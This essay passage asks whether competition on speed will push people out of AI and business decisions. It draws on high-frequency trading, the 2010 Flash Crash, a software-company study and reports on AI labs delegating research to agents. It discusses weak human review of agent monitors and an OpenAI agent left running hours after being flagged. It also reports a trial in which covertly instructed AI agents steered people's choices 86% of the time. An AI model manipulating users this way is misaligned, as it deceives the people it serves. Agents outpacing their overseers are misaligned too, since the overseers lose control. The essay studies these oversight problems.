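In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society without escaping human control, and reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". They expect people and organisations to stay in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They also expect companies to adopt AI slowly where safety matters. They think races may still happen, but within particular sectors, where regulators can deal with them one at a time.

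A company has a financial reason to prevent mistakes only if it bears some of the loss. In the earlier example, a human check cost $50 and prevented the $10,000 loss from a bad decision, so the company gained from checking if more than 0.5% of decisions were bad. This assumed that the company bore the whole loss and that customers did not mind waiting. Suppose instead that other people bear nine-tenths of the loss, or that each check also costs the company $450 in business lost to faster rivals. The table shows the share of bad decisions above which the company still gains from checking.

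| | Waiting costs nothing | Waiting costs $450 |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pays the whole loss** | 0.5% | 5% |
| **Company pays a tenth of the loss** | 5% | 50% |

With both changes, a company would save money by dropping the check even if four in ten of its decisions were bad. Narayanan and Kapoor's business argument is therefore strong where a company pays for its own errors and its customers can wait. Elsewhere it depends on regulation. Liability law can move a company from the bottom row to the top by making it pay for the harm it does to others. A rule requiring every firm to check its decisions can remove most of the cost of waiting, as in the bottleneck example.

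Hendrycks doubts that good business sense will be enough, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want common rules for all competitors, so the two sides agree on much of the remedy. They differ over whether regulators can work sector by sector. A bank regulator can require a person to approve loans, but it has less power over a general-purpose AI system that banks, hospitals and freight companies all use, or over automated firms in different industries that prefer to trade with one another. Boudry and Friederich conceded that AI's wide range of uses creates this difficulty.

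Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on preparing for large changes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and want evidence on the prospects of AI improving itself. They still expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress does. But they say institutions need serious reform, and that society's resilience, the most neglected defence against AI risks, must become central. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had disputed several points in the 2025 essay, including its claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

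The speed argument gives a reason to doubt that organisations' slowness to change will protect human decision-makers for long. An established company may take years to change its habits, but a new company can build its business around AI from the start. If customers prefer the new company, the work moves to machines even if the older company never reorganises.

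## The points in dispute and the evidence on each

Evidence can show whether customers move to faster, more automated companies, whether those companies take people out of important decisions, and whether rules can slow all competitors at once. Financial trading offers the best evidence on speed and rules, because people stopped making its fastest decisions long ago. Evidence from software companies and from AI companies' own research shows more about which decisions people still make.

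### Does speed decide who wins outside war?

If speed decides who wins in a market, a firm should lose nearly everything to a slightly faster rival, and firms should keep paying for speed even when it gains them nothing as a group. If slower firms can survive by competing on price, quality or judgment, the speed argument applies to that market weakly or not at all.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Their prices move together over an hour or a minute. But when one price jumps, the other takes a few thousandths of a second to follow, and in that time a trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one for a nearly certain profit. The economists found about a thousand such chances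 a day, together worth roughly $75 million a year.

As traders competed on speed, the typical price gap went from lasting 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit per unit traded stayed about the same. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete. Budish and colleagues call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to buy speed because the others do. In their model, ordinary investors ultimately pay for the race through worse prices.

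A blink lasts about 400 milliseconds, so no person could have exploited these gaps even in 2005. The race that cut them from 97 milliseconds to 7 was between machines, so it can't show why machines replaced human traders in the first place. The lower cost of electronic trading may have been enough of a reason. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, note that people handled most trades as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, and that electronic markets have generally made trading cheaper.

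A typical race between trading firms begins when public news makes an existing offer out of date. The firm that made the offer tries to cancel it while other firms try to accept it. Ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. To measure the races directly, Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies, including failed attempts to trade, for nine weeks in 2015.

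Shares in the 100 largest companies each had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but the economists estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets, and that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

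The speed argument holds almost exactly for these trades. But races made up only about 22% of trading volume in the largest shares, or 44% on the broadest definition that Aquilina and colleagues tried. Slower firms also survived inside the races, where firms outside the top six supplied about 58% of the offers that racing traders accepted. The economists show that a slow firm can stay in business by setting prices that cover its losses to fast ones.

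A faster reaction does not always bring a large reward. According to *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016), the prices of an S&P 500 fund and an S&P 500 futures contract respond to surprising economic announcements within five milliseconds. Trading quickly on an announcement earns only about $19,000 in the fund and $50,000 in the futures contract, and these profits have not grown as reactions have become faster.

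Stock trading becomes a race because everyone sees the same news at once, the right response is obvious, and the exchange handles orders one at a time, so the first order to arrive gets the profitable trade. Markets in bonds, currencies, options and commodities often work the same way, but few businesses outside finance do. Concert ticket sales, where bots buy up seats, are similar. Online advertising auctions finish too quickly for a person to approve each bid, but price matters more than arrival time, so an advertiser needs a machine only to meet the deadline.

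Elsewhere, speed matters only until a company is fast enough for its customers. A lender that answers in a minute may win borrowers from one that takes a week, but answering in ten seconds would gain it little more. A person can still approve the loan if borrowers will wait a day, but nobody can judge it properly within a minute.

### Which decisions do people still make?

If the speed argument is right, companies will give machines the work, then the checking, and eventually the approval of major decisions, because whatever people still do becomes the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people involved wherever mistakes are expensive. If companies dropped human checks even as errors increased, that would suggest competition was overriding their judgment. The machines' usefulness would be enough to explain the change if companies dropped checks only where machines did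 as well as people.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each developer completed per month. The company reached it in the tenth month. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer began using it. They accounted for company-wide trends by looking at colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

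Output barely changed when the executive announced the goal. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used AI more. This suggests that the tools' usefulness raised output more than the announcement did, although the announcement prompted many developers to try them. The gain was largest in newer code and very small in the oldest, which fits the idea that a new company can delegate more easily than an established one.

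As the company's output grew, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment. The company's goal had covered only output, but faster writing made review the bottleneck, and machines took over much of that work too. This shift did not require a faster rival. Competition may have led the company to set the goal, but He and colleagues did not measure that.

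Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which supports usefulness as the explanation. Relying on automated review seems to have done the company little harm, though a rare and serious fault might take longer to appear.

Other cases show pressure from managers more clearly. He and colleagues note that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55% of code changes in some groups as of late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Targets for AI use, rather than for results, push employees to delegate sooner than they would choose to. Managers might set such targets because they fear their rivals, or because they expect the benefits to come only with practice, as happened with the 802 developers.

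AI companies are a harder test because they compete intensely and have the most capable agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have disclosed about delegating their own research and development to AI. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The report separates the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions about what to study and what to approve. The table distinguishes the companies' disclosures from the researchers' conclusions.

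| | What companies have disclosed | What Pistillo and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Anthropic's model Claude writes over 90% of the code the company adopts. It "led" 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. | Companies have almost finished handing over the work. |
| **Review** | Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50. | People review about 0.0001% of the activity or less. |
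| **Decisions** | People still set the general direction and make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. | Companies may soon delegate these decisions, and could complete the whole handoff in 2027 or 2028. |

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions, but their main text doesn't support this. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task when it does most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured. The 26% is an estimate that relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

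The review figures also need careful interpretation. By Anthropic's count, people read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues estimate what share of all activity people review from Anthropic's statement that monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Their percentage covers only dedicated safety review on one internal platform, so it leaves out the checking that engineers do while directing agents. People never read tens of millions of transcripts a week, so machines have not taken most of this reviewing from anyone. But Anthropic depends heavily on its monitors and has acknowledged that it did not extensively test the human review of what they flag.

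Google DeepMind's figures show more human involvement than Anthropic's. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The difference is smaller than it looks, because the companies measured different kinds of work and Google might count a task that Claude led under supervision as one that a person steered.

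Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the October finding on progress, but it is compatible with the 88% figure, because "recursive self-improvement" here includes AI that helps scientists build its successors.

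Anthropic has a reason to remove people from more of the process. It reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a session that never waited could finish in a fifth of the time. A company with no rivals would also want to save that time. Competition makes the delay matter more, especially if an early lead in AI that builds AI could become a lasting one, as AI companies expect.

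Better models explain the rise from under 1% to 26% more easily than competition, since the companies were already rivals in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Rivalry may explain why Anthropic used such abilities so quickly. Researchers could help separate the two causes by comparing how much a company delegates before and after a rival overtakes it, but companies publish figures irregularly and choose their own measures.

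People still make the largest decisions, which is the best evidence that delegation has limits, but their approval may mean less than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. They propose that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals with the real ones and count how many of the flawed ones people reject. If people approved nearly all the flawed proposals, they would be signing off on decisions without really making them.

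### Can rules slow everyone at once?

Governments can manage the problem that the speed argument describes if rules that bind every competitor work even among very fast machines. Hendrycks's pessimism has a stronger basis if companies can avoid such rules or if nobody has the authority to impose them.

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 provides a test from trading. Hendrycks and colleagues describe algorithms that amplified ordinary market fluctuations until about a trillion dollars of share value disappeared within minutes. The official report, by staff of the US regulators for shares and futures, gives people a larger role in the crash. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, summarised the report as finding "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

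The crash then developed in several steps:

1. An investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The firm had set it to sell at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, without regard to price or time.
2. Fast traders bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.
3. Traders who exploit price gaps between markets carried the fall from futures into shares.
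4. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and its price began to recover.
5. Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' systems had paused automatically so that people could assess the danger, and some firms withdrew altogether. With so few real offers left, some shares sold for a penny.

CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credits the five-second pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is a long time for an algorithm but barely enough for a person to notice a problem, so the pause probably helped machines more than people. Pausing everyone together worked better than individual firms pausing on their own, which gave people time to think but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

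Hendrycks and colleagues are right that interacting algorithms turned a large sale into a crash. But people had set the selling program to ignore the price, and an automatic rule stopped the fall in futures before most of the damage became permanent. The crash therefore supports their warning about speed, though the rule is an example of a remedy missing from their comparison with war.

In June 2010 the US share regulator approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The halt gave people time to intervene, and traders could not avoid it by moving to another US exchange. But the rule did not slow the competition between trading programs on ordinary days.

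Budish and colleagues want to end the race for speed by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second. It would then find the price at which supply met demand and complete all matching trades at that price. Arriving a millionth of a second earlier would almost never matter, so firms would have to compete on price instead.

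Batch auctions would remove the reward for extra speed but still leave these decisions to computers, because people can't respond to news in a tenth of a second. Regulators have been slow to take up such ideas. Aquilina and colleagues observed in 2021 that there was still no broad consensus on which rules, if any, to adopt.

AI companies could adopt something like the futures exchange's pause for their own agents. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. The exchange halted trading before anyone understood the problem, whereas OpenAI left the agent running while people investigated. An automatic halt would have been safer, but it would also have interrupted work after every false alarm.

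Slowing the whole industry is harder. Leaders of AI companies have publicly supported a slower pace, as one would expect in a collective action problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to delay products could look like a conspiracy against customers.

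On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one.

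Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. If the companies did agree, a concern for safety might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe work. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

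A government could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the delay itself, as the stock market regulator did with circuit breakers. But it would need to know what to slow down, and AI companies mostly choose what to disclose about their internal agents, whereas exchanges record every order. Pistillo and colleagues want a common reporting standard covering how quickly people deal with flagged problems and which decisions a company will never delegate. With that information, the US government could set limits for every American AI company. However, halting trading in an American stock works because most of that trading happens on American exchanges, while AI research could continue in China as American companies waited.
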